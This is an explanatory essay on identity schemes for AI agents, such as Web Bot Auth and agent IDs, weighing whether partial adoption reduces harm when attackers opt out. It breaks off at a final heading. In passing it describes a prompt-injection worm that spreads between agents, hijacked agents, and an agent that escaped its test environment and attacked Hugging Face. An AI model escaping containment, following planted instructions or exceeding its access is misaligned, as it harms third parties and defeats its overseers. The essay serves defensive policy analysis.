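# Whether identifying compliant AI agents reduces harm when bad actors opt out

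## What agent identification establishes and who can avoid it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying, making phone calls or running code, with limited human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it or has it run on their behalf. Agents now book trips, compare prices and fill shopping baskets on websites designed for people, and the owners of those sites often cannot tell whose agent is using them. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have therefore proposed that agents carry an identity that a website, phone network or other service can check.

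The main objection to most of these schemes is that they are voluntary. Someone who uses agents to test stolen card numbers has no reason to join, so critics conclude that identification covers only operators who were already willing to cooperate and doesn't affect attackers. Supporters think that even a partly adopted scheme can reduce total harm. The disagreement depends partly on facts about attackers and markets. It also depends on what an agent's identity establishes and who can do without one, which are more basic questions that both camps sometimes get wrong.

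### What an agent identity contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, describe an ID as an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to a particular agent. The attributes are any information that might help someone decide how to deal with that agent, such as the company that deploys it, its safety certifications, its past incidents and any agent that launched it. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which means little by itself but lets a regulator look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

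Chan and colleagues attach the ID to an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with one system. They do this because two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently, either because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. They would include the user's name only where the stakes are high, and would perhaps let only government authorities see it.

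A recipient can rely on an ID only if the ID hasn't been altered, the claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. Cryptography helps a good deal against tampering, forged IDs and genuine IDs attached to other agents, but it doesn't help the recipient decide whether to trust the author.

An agent identity is a checkable identifier together with any attributes that someone has vouched for. The identified tier consists of agents that present such an identity and can be traced to someone responsible for them. An operator who runs an agent without presenting an identity is opting out, whether to do harm or for innocent reasons. Chan and colleagues wanted agents without IDs to keep their access to services, but suggested that a payment service might limit the rate at which those agents can act.

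### Identity, authority and intent

Identifying an agent does not establish whether it is allowed to do what it is asking to do. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that books a trip over its user's budget. The airline could know exactly which software made the booking without knowing that the user had set a limit. Conversely, a service can establish that an agent has authority for some action without learning the name of the person who granted it.

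Identifying an agent does not establish its intent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on bot identity in October 2025. Its charter, announced in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers authenticating agents but leaves out authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intent, and tracking bots' reputations. TinyFish, a vendor of web agents, points out that one key can sign requests for a company's own crawler or for a service acting on behalf of thousands of unrelated people, and the receiving site cannot tell which from the signature.

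Verifying an agent identity does not establish that an AI model is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a program can log in with a person's password.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The most developed scheme for websites is Web Bot Auth, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. Until then, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), sites had relied on two weak signals. The first is the user agent string, a line of text in which a visiting program names itself, but any program can copy another's string. The second is the visitor's network (IP) address, but cloud companies share and reassign addresses among their customers, so lists of trusted addresses quickly become outdated.

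Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signed request, which carries a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, specifies the following procedure.

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone holding the public key can check one.
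2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, usually a small file at a fixed location on a web domain that it controls.
3. For each request, the agent software assembles a short text, *m*. It contains at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the key directory, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a tag marking the signature's purpose. The software computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends it with the request.
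4. The site, or a security company standing in front of it, reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the keys there and picks the one whose fingerprint matches. It can keep a copy for later visits.
5. The site rebuilds *m* from the request as it arrived and computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The request passes if the answer is yes and the expiry time has not gone by.

Google, for example, signs some requests from Google-Agent, the label for certain AI agents that run on its infrastructure. The signed requests name a key directory on a domain that Google controls. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains how site owners can verify these requests and advises them to keep using network addresses as well, because Google does not yet sign every request.

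Meunier and Major ask sites to distinguish between a signature that verifies, one that fails, and one the site lacks the information to check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. A site that treated missing information as a failure would turn away honest agents whenever their operator had an outage.

### What a signature proves, and what its absence proves

A successful signature check proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

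The draft allows a signature to cover the name of the site but not the page requested or the data submitted. Anyone who obtains a request signed this way can reuse the signature at the same site, with different contents, until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare, according to Rijo, suggests about a minute. An operator can also have the signature cover more of the request. If a key is stolen, the operator cannot revoke it and can only remove it from the directory, so sites go on accepting it until they next refresh their copies.

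The address is also a weak identifier because an operator with a bad record can drop it and set up another. The protocol makes no attempt to stop this and "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests." Recognition benefits these clients because a shop that has seen a year of good behaviour from one address can extend it some trust, and an impostor cannot exploit that trust without the private key. But a signature from an address the shop has never seen gives the shop very little reason to trust the client.

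A site learns even less from a missing signature. Most web requests have none, including nearly all those that people send from their own browsers. Meunier and Major therefore conclude that an unsigned request gives a site no information about the sender, who could be a person, an honest bot or someone evading detection. This conclusion depends on how many legitimate agents sign. If nearly all of them did, and a site had other grounds for thinking a visitor was automated, a missing signature would be some evidence that the visitor was not legitimate. Many legitimate agents currently don't sign, so sites still have to rely on their existing methods of detecting bots.

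*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their technical traces, calls voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some agents never identify themselves. These systems are ineffective at finding agents that hide, but the IETF charter put that task out of scope from the start.

### Where the standard and its adoption stand

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a finished standard. The working group's charter called for it to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026. At a November 2025 meeting in Montréal, several participants objected to the documents and wanted the group to define the problem and its use cases first (IETF, 2025). Another participant warned that anyone can host somebody else's public key at their own address. To counter this, the current draft recommends that the key directory carry signatures showing that whoever published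 the keys also holds the matching private keys.

The working group did not adopt the draft as its own document until 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Companies were already using the protocol by then. According to Rijo, it ran in production for about ten months while the working group had no documents of its own.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon signs browser traffic from AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Amazon uses a single service key but plans separate keys for each customer. Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, and the hosting company Vercel and the shopping platform Shopify have added support for verifying them. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

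Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found only one that did, the ChatGPT agent. The largest recent change concerns Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which browses and shops for people from cloud servers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed signatures on some Muse requests from about 12 October 2026. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of the month the researcher still saw only a relatively small number of signed requests. Muse matters more than most agents because it accounted for the majority of the agent requests that one security firm observed, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026). If Meta signed all of Muse's traffic, the signed share of agent visits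 could jump within weeks without any change in what attackers do.

### Three layers: maker, model host, agent software

Whether an operator can avoid being identified depends on how the agent is set up. People often confuse three facts about that setup: who made the model, where the model runs, and where the agent software runs. The model is the trained network that decides what to do next. The agent software passes the task to the model, gets back an instruction such as "open this page", and carries it out. Websites interact only with the agent software or a browser it controls, so signing happens there.

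Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, was among the first agents that Cloudflare recognised as signed. In *The age of agents*, Lee quotes a Block engineer as saying that the company designed it to run locally. If someone installs Goose on a home laptop and asks it to compare broadband prices, the laptop can send the task to a model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, receive an instruction, and open the broadband company's page over the household's own connection. The owner can edit the software so that it signs nothing, but the model provider still processes every step of the task and can suspend the account. Used this way, Goose is a hosted agent, one whose model runs on a provider's servers, even though its software runs on the laptop.

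A company can still have some control over an agent built on an open-weight model, even though anyone can download and run the model's parameters. Often a company serves the model to paying customers from its own machines. That company can monitor or suspend an agent just as the provider of a closed model can, although the model's maker no longer controls the model. An agent has no model provider only when its operator runs the model on hardware that the operator owns or rents. Such an agent is self-hosted, which corresponds to what Chan and colleagues call decentralised deployment.

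| Arrangement | Who decides whether requests carry a signature | Who can monitor or suspend the agent at the model |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs both the model and the agent software | That company | That company |
| Agent software at home, model on its developer's servers | The operator | The developer |
| Agent software at home, open-weight model on another company's servers | The operator | The company serving the model |
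| Agent software and model both on hardware the operator owns or rents | The operator | No model provider |

The operator can leave off the signature in every arrangement except the first, and even there a customer who dislikes being identified can choose a different product. Avoiding the model's host is harder, because the operator needs a model they can download and the hardware to run it. The argument that attackers will not sign is therefore correct about nearly everyone, but only attackers in the last row are outside any provider's control.

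Some agents drive a remote browser that a separate company runs in the cloud, and that company may sign the requests. Meunier and Major give an example in which a user's agent and the remote browser each add a signature. Together, the signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

### Four groups of agents

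Two distinctions, between harmful and benign conduct and between identified and unidentified agents, give four groups.

A ChatGPT agent that books a flight for a customer and signs its requests is both benign and identified. The site's operator can recognise the agent next time and knows which company to contact if something goes wrong.

Identified agents can also cause harm. A customer may use a reputable service for fraud, an attacker may hijack an honest user's agent, or the agent may malfunction. These agents are awkward to block when a service's customers share a key, because blocking the key also blocks every other customer. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

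Some unidentified agents are benign. Until October 2026, Muse fetched product pages for ordinary shoppers without a signature. Someone running a home-made script may never have heard of Web Bot Auth. Others have reasons to stay unrecognised that most people would respect. Flanagan mentions using an agent to manage a medical condition, or to look for new work without the current client finding out.

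Critics are concerned about harmful, unidentified agents, including bots that test stolen cards and bots that copy a shop's entire price list against its wishes.

A valid signature is not enough to identify an agent's operator, because somebody can register a new domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures without being traceable. Identification takes a further step, such as Cloudflare's requirement that operators register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. The value of that step depends on how carefully the verifier checks operators. The distinction between harmful and benign agents is less clear, because it depends on what an agent does on a given occasion, and one service with thousands of customers can carry out both harmful and benign requests in the same minute. A site can check the signature when a request arrives, but it usually learns of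 any harm later, if at all.

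## The case that identification only sorts those who cooperate

Sceptics of agent identification doubt that the people who most need identifying will ever produce a signature, though they rarely dispute that the signatures work.

1. An agent has a verifiable identity only if somebody issues it or vouches for it, and that somebody has to be willing to cooperate.
2. Operators who intend serious harm are the least willing, because they have the most to lose from exposure.
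3. Those operators can get capable tools from outside the scheme.
4. Therefore attribution, liability and deterrence fail where they are most needed.

Attribution means working out which person or organisation is behind an action. When attribution fails, liability and deterrence tend to fail too, because a court can't make anyone pay without knowing who is responsible, and would-be attackers have little to fear from a court that can't find them.

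### Why the premises are plausible

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) provide much of the support for this argument, although they do not oppose identification. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, they consider agents that meet on the open internet, where no central body sets the rules. There, identity-based controls reach only the agents whose operators have adopted a compatible standard. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to others, and a self-hosted agent has no comparable issuer. No participant can compel the others to join, and there may be no body with the standing to issue identities across so many jurisdictions.

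Letting operators create their own identities doesn't remove the need for cooperation. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a system built on decentralised identifiers, in which the agent's controller generates the cryptographic keys and registers the identity, and a separate issuer verifies claims about the agent. Like Web Bot Auth, this system can identify an agent only if its controller chooses to take part.

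Serious attackers will, almost by definition, be unwilling to identify themselves, since someone planning a fraud gains nothing from being traceable. They might still present an identity if it is easy to get and can't be traced to them. One party could then pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per owner. Most of those agents may be harmless, but banning any one of them would achieve little.

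Anyone can download an open-weight model outside the scheme, and an identified agent may pass work to one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of how to trace agents' actions to people, gives the example of a log in which an agent calling itself a version of Claude sought unauthorised access to a network. The bad decision might have come from an open-source model working as a subagent. An investigator would learn little from the name in the log about where the decision was made, though a verified link to the operator would at least provide someone to ask.

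Advocates of identification concede much of this. In their 2024 proposal for agent IDs, Chan and colleagues describe a case in which someone starts an agent that creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. If each sub-agent gives the phone company an ID linked to the original agent, the police can follow the links back to the user. But the user could run the agents at home or choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, and Chan and colleagues do not work out how IDs would function for agents that people run themselves. People could also lend their IDs, or use them to get something for somebody else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor.

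Chan and colleagues reply that the phone company could refuse to connect any agent without an ID. Both sides therefore agree that scammers won't volunteer to identify their agents, but they disagree about how much a scammer can still do without an ID.

### Four cases in which cooperation fails

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a 2026 position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns these observations into a criticism of how people design identity schemes. It covers schemes run by AI providers, signed "agent cards" that describe an agent, registries of decentralised identifiers, and frameworks that several kinds of organisation run together. All of these assume that a willing party issues or attests the identity. The paper treats that assumption as a safety vulnerability in its own right and names four cases in which it fails:

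- **Open-source models with no provider.** Nobody stands between the operator and the model, so nobody can attach an identity that the operator doesn't want.
- **Partly cooperative labs.** Their transparency varies, so an ID from one of them could be genuine and still omit what an investigator needs.
- **Adversarial providers.** These have an incentive to evade attribution, and their word about a customer is worth very little.
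- **Jurisdictions beyond a regulator's reach.** A rule that every provider must identify its agents does not bind a provider in a country that ignores the rule.

A regulator could require a partly cooperative lab to disclose more if the lab is within its jurisdiction, but a disclosure rule has no effect on a model that has no provider.

According to the paper, attribution, liability, audit and deterrence "fail at exactly the moments they are most needed." It recommends that designers make resistance to adversaries a basic requirement and that researchers concentrate on the cases in which nobody cooperates. This amounts to a call for a harder kind of identification, so anyone who wants to drop identification altogether needs an argument the paper doesn't make.

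Identifying agents whose operators do not cooperate is partly possible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a harmful agent to the account behind its model without any help from the operator. The method requires the company that hosts the model to search its records honestly. It can therefore cover an open-weight model that a company serves to customers, but not one that the operator hosts, and it fails if the host colludes with the attacker.

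### Checking the action instead of the actor

Another response to uncooperative operators is to rely less on knowing who they are. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, observes that the identity layer being built for agents will let a website identify who is requesting access but not determine whether to grant it.

Loosemore (2026) develops the idea in most detail in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses. He points out that some agents sign their requests, while others work inside the customer's own browser, app or phone. In the second case, a service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer in person. Bot-detection software may sometimes indicate that a program is clicking, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised the program to act. Loosemore concludes that services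 should treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action.

He proposes limiting any action that really matters when a request arrives with no evidence of who sent it. He lists a spending cap, a new confirmation request sent to the person, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

Suppose an energy company receives a request, from a customer's logged-in session, to pay a £400 credit balance into a new bank account. The company can't tell whether the request came from the customer, the customer's agent, or an agent that an attacker has hijacked. It can still limit payouts to £100 a day and hold the new bank details until the customer approves them through a phone number already on file. It can also send a receipt explaining how to challenge the payment, and wait a day before releasing the money so the customer has time to do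 so. These measures apply equally to signed and unsigned requests, so a thief gains nothing by opting out of identification.

The same measures protect the company against a properly identified agent that has gone wrong. Loosemore notes that a hijacked agent won't stay within its permission, whereas a well-behaved one does so anyway.

Another advantage of limits is that a service can introduce them on its own. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Oversight layers, which let someone review an agent's actions and intervene, and rollbacks, which undo those actions, help with malfunctioning agents even if few organisations adopt them. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that an organisation with very limited resources might therefore favour tools that don't need wide adoption, although they take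 no position on overall priorities. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations whose agents deal with strangers treat the other party as untrusted, limit the stakes, and set hard limits on how fast their own agents can act. They warn that choosing those thresholds is difficult.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that after-the-fact sanctions based on identity are unsuited to agents, and that communication protocols should constrain agents' behaviour in advance. Reputation works, they argue, when its holder stays much the same over time and responds to punishment. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, and a change to any of these may change how it behaves. A good record from last year may therefore describe what is in effect a different agent, and the present one may not respond to sanctions at all.

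This argument seems right about giving a piece of software something like a credit score, but it is less convincing about tracing an agent to its operator. A fine costs a company money no matter how often it has changed its software, and the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to check the next version.

### What limits on actions leave uncovered

Limits on actions still depend on identity, but mostly the customer's rather than the agent's. The energy company can ask "are you sure?" only because it already knows who to ask. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to build on the sign-in systems they already use.

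Similarly, a spending cap protects a service only if something stops an attacker from opening more accounts. An attacker who can take at most *c* through each of *n* accounts can take at most *n* × *c* in total. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from multiple fake accounts. If Spotify had capped the payments each account could generate, the fraudster's natural response would have been to create more accounts.

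Some harms involve no step where asking for confirmation would help. A bot that copies a shop's entire price list only reads pages, and the shop can't take the prices back. In many scams the victims make the payment themselves and would answer yes to "are you sure?" Volume is also a problem. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a commercial AI platform started filing them. Each objection might be legitimate and within any sensible limit, and he accepts that his approach won't deal with all of this pressure.

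Confirmations also become less effective with use. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that people may ignore alerts that are too frequent or complicated, and that they tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Some harms can't be undone, such as physical harm from an agent that operates a robot. When actions are easy to undo, developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents, because someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

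*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, makes the most direct case against relying on limits alone. No preventive system catches everything, and someone has to attribute the harms that get through. A service could "still have no defendant" after watching everything an anonymous agent does.

Loosemore proposes using limits alongside identity checks. Under his checklist, when an agent declares itself, the service first checks for the operator's signature and refuses entry without one. It then checks what the customer permitted, and finally applies its own limits. He wants organisations to prepare both for a future in which agents declare themselves and for a messier one in which many are practically indistinguishable from people. He says he doesn't know whether methods from early payment schemes will carry over to benefits, health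 or housing.

The case for using limits instead of identity is strong when the harm has to pass through one reversible step at a firm that knows its customer, as with the energy company's refund. It is much weaker for scam calls, copied data and floods of individually acceptable requests.

### How much the argument proves

The usefulness of identification depends on how much an unwilling person loses by staying out. The sceptic's premises, that identity needs a willing issuer and that attackers are unwilling, are both fairly safe, but they only weakly support the sceptic's conclusion. A getaway driver won't willingly display a traceable number plate, yet plates are still useful, partly because most drivers have them and partly because driving without one attracts attention.

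The sceptical argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about tools outside the scheme, which requires more than the existence of capable models elsewhere. Those models have to be good enough for the attacker's purpose, and the services the attacker wants to reach have to admit unidentified agents on roughly the same terms as identified ones. If either condition fails, opting out puts the attacker at a disadvantage. The argument can still hold if that disadvantage is small, but sceptics can't simply assume there is none.

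Some serious attackers still use models hosted by a provider instead of running their own. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. In both campaigns, the attackers used accounts to access models on a provider's servers. This evidence is limited because providers can discover abuse of their own services but can't see what happens on an attacker's hardware. The attackers might also have switched if hosted models had been riskier to use. But the two cases show that some capable attackers preferred a hosted model when other models were available.

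The conclusion of the sceptical argument is also too broad, because investigators can sometimes trace an agent that carries no identity by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and legal orders. Chocron and colleagues consider these methods sufficient for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimated that in their scam-call case, IDs would save the police time but not necessarily let them do anything they couldn't otherwise do. Supporters of identification therefore can't count the whole value of catching a scammer as a benefit of IDs.

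Identification can reduce total harm even if all the worst actors opt out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 100 units of harm a year. Attackers who will never identify themselves cause 60, and the other 40 come from careless, hijacked or malfunctioning agents whose operators are willing to be identified. If identification does nothing about the 60 but lets services prevent a quarter of the 40, the total falls to 90.

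The total would stay at 100 only if identification prevented no harm by the agents that join and did not hinder the attackers who don't, or if new harm cancelled out any benefit, for instance because people trusted verified agents too much. Enough new harm could raise the total. The sceptic's premises don't establish which of these would happen.

The 40 in this example is made up, but the real figure is unlikely to be zero. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three prominent incidents, two of which involved agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three incidents are not a representative sample, and an ID might not have prevented either of those two, but they do show that some harm comes from operators that an ID scheme could reach.

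Sceptics may mean that partial identification has no effect on total harm. This strong claim doesn't follow from the premises, and it would be surprising if it were exactly true. They may instead mean that partial identification has no effect on the gravest harms, which come from attackers with the skill and money to run their own models or find a provider that protects them. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it is closer to what *Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property* argues.

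Identification could be a poor priority even if it slightly reduces total harm. If a single attack by a well-funded group could cause 10,000 units of harm, preventing 10 units a year from malfunctioning shopping agents would make little difference, and a sceptic could still want the effort spent elsewhere. To answer that sceptic, supporters would have to show either that the smaller harms add up to a large share of the total or that the most dangerous attackers also lose something by opting out.

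## The case that a partial tier still reduces harm

Supporters of agent identification can accept that attackers will opt out and still expect total harm to fall. Identifying some agents lets services, investigators and model providers act differently, and attackers still have to deal with those organisations.

The main statements of this view are the 2024 proposal for agent IDs by Chan and colleagues and the 2025 paper on agent infrastructure by Chan, Wei and colleagues. These papers and later work on web standards support four ways that a partial tier could reduce harm. Recognising harmless agents lets a service concentrate on the others. An identity requirement makes each attempted attack more expensive. A service that keeps agents in a separate channel can slow or close that channel in an emergency. And a company that hosts agents can identify all of them, including those whose users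 would rather stay anonymous.

### Concentrating scrutiny on the rest

A site that wants to stop harmful bots usually has to guess which visitors are automated. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, mentions some of the usual clues, such as a high volume of requests, very short gaps between them and an apparent attempt to fetch the whole site. An honest price-comparison agent can leave the same clues as a bot that copies a shop's price list, so stricter blocking stops more of the harmful bots but also turns away customers.

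Signatures help by taking honest agents out of the pool of suspects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's software flags 500 automated visits a day, 20 of them from bots testing stolen cards. The shop's one fraud analyst has time to examine 50 visits, so if she picks at random she will find about 2 of the 20. Now suppose that 400 of the 480 honest visits carry signatures she trusts. She can pick her 50 from the remaining 100 and find about 10. The card testers are now five times as likely to be caught, even though they haven't changed their behaviour.

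The benefit stays small until many honest visits are signed. If only 40 were signed, she would find about 2.2 card testers instead of 2. The example also assumes that card testers don't sign, but untrustworthy parties sometimes do seek certification. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a study by Edelman in which websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without one.

Signatures can also reduce the harm that blocking does to honest agents. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that sites mostly respond to abusive traffic by blocking its network address. This shuts out everyone else who uses the address, perhaps indefinitely, and gives them little idea of what went wrong. Honest agents often run on cloud addresses that they share with strangers. A site that checks signatures could block such an address sooner, because it could still admit the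 signed agents behind it.

Cloudflare presented Web Bot Auth as a way to recognise wanted bots while continuing to block malicious ones. Lee describes the company's plan to let its larger customers write a single security rule for all signed agents. Sites would still have to guess about unsigned visitors, but there would be fewer of them.

### Raising the cost of each attempt

If a service requires an identity, an attacker has to get one, and will need another when the service blocks the first. Let *F* be the cost of an identity and *k* the number of attempts it lasts. The requirement adds *F*/*k* to the cost of each attempt.

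Rescorla and Barnes give $100 as an example of what an issuer might charge for an identity. If the identity lasts 1,000 attempts, the charge adds ten cents to each. That would deter a card tester who makes five cents per attempt but hardly affect a fraudster who makes $50. An honest operator who uses the same identity for a million requests pays a hundredth of a cent per request, so the burden falls mainly on people who keep getting blocked. How many real attackers work on margins of a few cents is an empirical question.

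Attackers might avoid the fee by borrowing an ID. Chan and colleagues expect owners to be wary of lending, since the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation.

A system can hinder attackers without making them traceable. Rescorla and Barnes propose one in which an issuer checks a bot's operator and gives the bot an endorsement. The bot then proves to a site that it holds a valid endorsement, without revealing which one, and receives a credential with a limited number of uses. Each proof includes a value that stays the same for one endorsement at one site during a set period, so the site can detect attempts to redeem it twice. The site never learns who the operator is. Agents with such credentials fall outside the identified tier, but running out of credentials still hinders an attacker.

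Because bots stay anonymous, the site can't put a single misbehaving one on a blocklist, so *k* depends on the usage limit and not on how quickly the site detects abuse. Rescorla and Barnes also concede that a bot can collect many credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are weak, and that some misuse becomes harder to detect, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts.

Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, says that Apple's Private Access Tokens have shown rate limits of this kind to be effective for sites. Since 2022 Apple has given its users limited batches of one-time tokens, which they can present to websites without their visits being linked. Tokens are scarce because getting them requires an approved device, and Mozilla objects that this lets the manufacturer decide which software is acceptable. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes applying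 privacy-preserving rate limits to agents.

All of this assumes the service treats agents without an identity differently. If it admits them on the same terms, the attacker never has to incur *F*.

### The scam-call scenario

Chan and colleagues' scam-call case shows how much depends on that assumption. The scammer's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps using models from several companies, and each asks a telephone service to place calls. Each request includes an ID that names the company running the sub-agent and links to the original agent's ID. The telephone service connects the call and stores the sub-agent's ID in its call record.

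When victims complain, the telephone service alerts the police, who look up the IDs for the reported calls to find out which companies to approach. If the police need the companies' logs, they get a warrant. They then follow the links to the company that ran the original agent, which can identify the user.

The links matter because the scam is spread across several companies, each of which might see only a customer making a modest number of calls. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that ordinary access tokens can't connect an agent's activity at one service with its activity at another, or a sub-agent with the agent that created it. Linked IDs could make both connections, so a few complaints might expose the whole operation.

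A determined user can break the links between sessions. Chan and colleagues give the example of copying one session's contents into a new one by hand, which leaves the company with no record that the two are connected. A company could look for similar inputs across a customer's sessions, but this would be more invasive, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

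A scammer can also operate without an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone service could require one. This is a good partial answer, because a scammer who avoids every AI company may still need a telephone line. A well-funded attacker with a private model would face the same requirement.

But the telephone service has to know which callers to ask. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that a business that deals with both agents and traditional software may find it hard to require IDs, because traditional software doesn't have them. The telephone service could demand an ID from every automated caller, but that would burden many businesses that have nothing to do with AI agents, such as a clinic that automates its appointment reminders. Alternatively, it could try to tell agents apart by their behaviour. Other telephone services would also need to do the same, or the scammer could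 move to the most permissive one.

### Slowing or closing an agent channel

Chan, Wei and colleagues define an agent channel as a way to separate agents' traffic from other traffic to a service. It could be a special software interface or dedicated infrastructure, such as a reserved block of network addresses. A guest Wi-Fi network similarly lets visitors online while restricting what their devices can do.

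Their main example of an emergency is a worm made of text or images. An agent reads a malicious message, follows the instructions in it and passes the message on to other agents. Suppose such a worm spreads through the messages on a holiday-rental site. If agents and people use the same interface, the site must either close to everyone or let the worm spread. If agents have their own channel, the site can close that channel, or limit how many messages each agent can send, while people keep booking rooms.

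This mechanism doesn't require the attacker to cooperate, because the agents that spread the worm belong mostly to ordinary users, who had no reason to avoid the channel.

Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that agent channels would probably be less effective if few agents used them, because monitoring would miss incidents and a shutdown would leave other agents running. In a simple model of a worm, each infected agent infects *R* others, agents meet at random, and closing the channel completely isolates the share *s* of agents that use it. Each infected agent outside the channel then infects *R* × (1 − *s*) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, which means that *s* must exceed 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 3, the channel has to hold more than two thirds of all agents. If it holds a fifth, each infected agent outside still infects 2.4 others, and the outbreak keeps growing.

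Services can attract agents to a dedicated channel by making it faster and simpler to use, or by setting tighter rate limits on the human interface. In 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues suggested that encouraging the use of agent channels might be urgent because agents still had trouble with websites designed for people. Agents now shop on ordinary websites, so a channel has to offer them something better than those sites do.

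IDs allow a narrower response when only one agent is causing trouble. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that gathers recommendations from many services and begins to malfunction, spamming discussion forums and sending faulty requests elsewhere. Any one service can revoke the agent's access, but that doesn't protect the next service it visits. If the agent gives every service the same ID, the company running it receives several complaints about one agent and can shut it down. This works only if the company responds, and Chan and colleagues are unsure how much damage such disruptions would do.

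### Identifying users who would rather stay anonymous

The sceptic is right that somebody willing has to issue an identity, but that party doesn't have to be the person using the agent. Lee explains that, under Cloudflare's definition, an end user generally directs a signed agent, while the infrastructure or browsing platform signs the requests.

Suppose someone uses a hosted shopping agent to buy goods with stolen cards. The provider signs every request its agents make, including these. When a shop complains, the provider can look for the purchases in its records and suspend the account. The thief never agreed to be identified, and can avoid it only by switching to another agent, which might be less capable or harder to set up. This works fully only if the provider signs every request, which Google doesn't yet do.

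The model's host keeps records even when a user's own software leaves out the signature. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators, like everyone else, use hosted models because these models are easy to access and offer the best capabilities. Some platforms also connect hosted models to telephone lines, which gives scammers most of the equipment they need.

Their tracing method uses those records. An investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to a scam message, and notes the time. The model's host then searches its logs for that content around that time and finds the account. A scammer could filter out an odd code, so Chocron and colleagues also use content that the agent needs for its task, because removing it makes the agent worse at the scam. The method doesn't require agents to register in advance or continuously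 reveal who operates them.

Identification by the provider also helps when nobody is trying to hide an agent's origin. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in its test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene, so the companies connected the two events only when their investigations converged. A provider signature on the traffic might have saved time, although an escaped agent may well send its traffic by a route that the provider doesn't sign.

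### Requiring an identity or merely rewarding one

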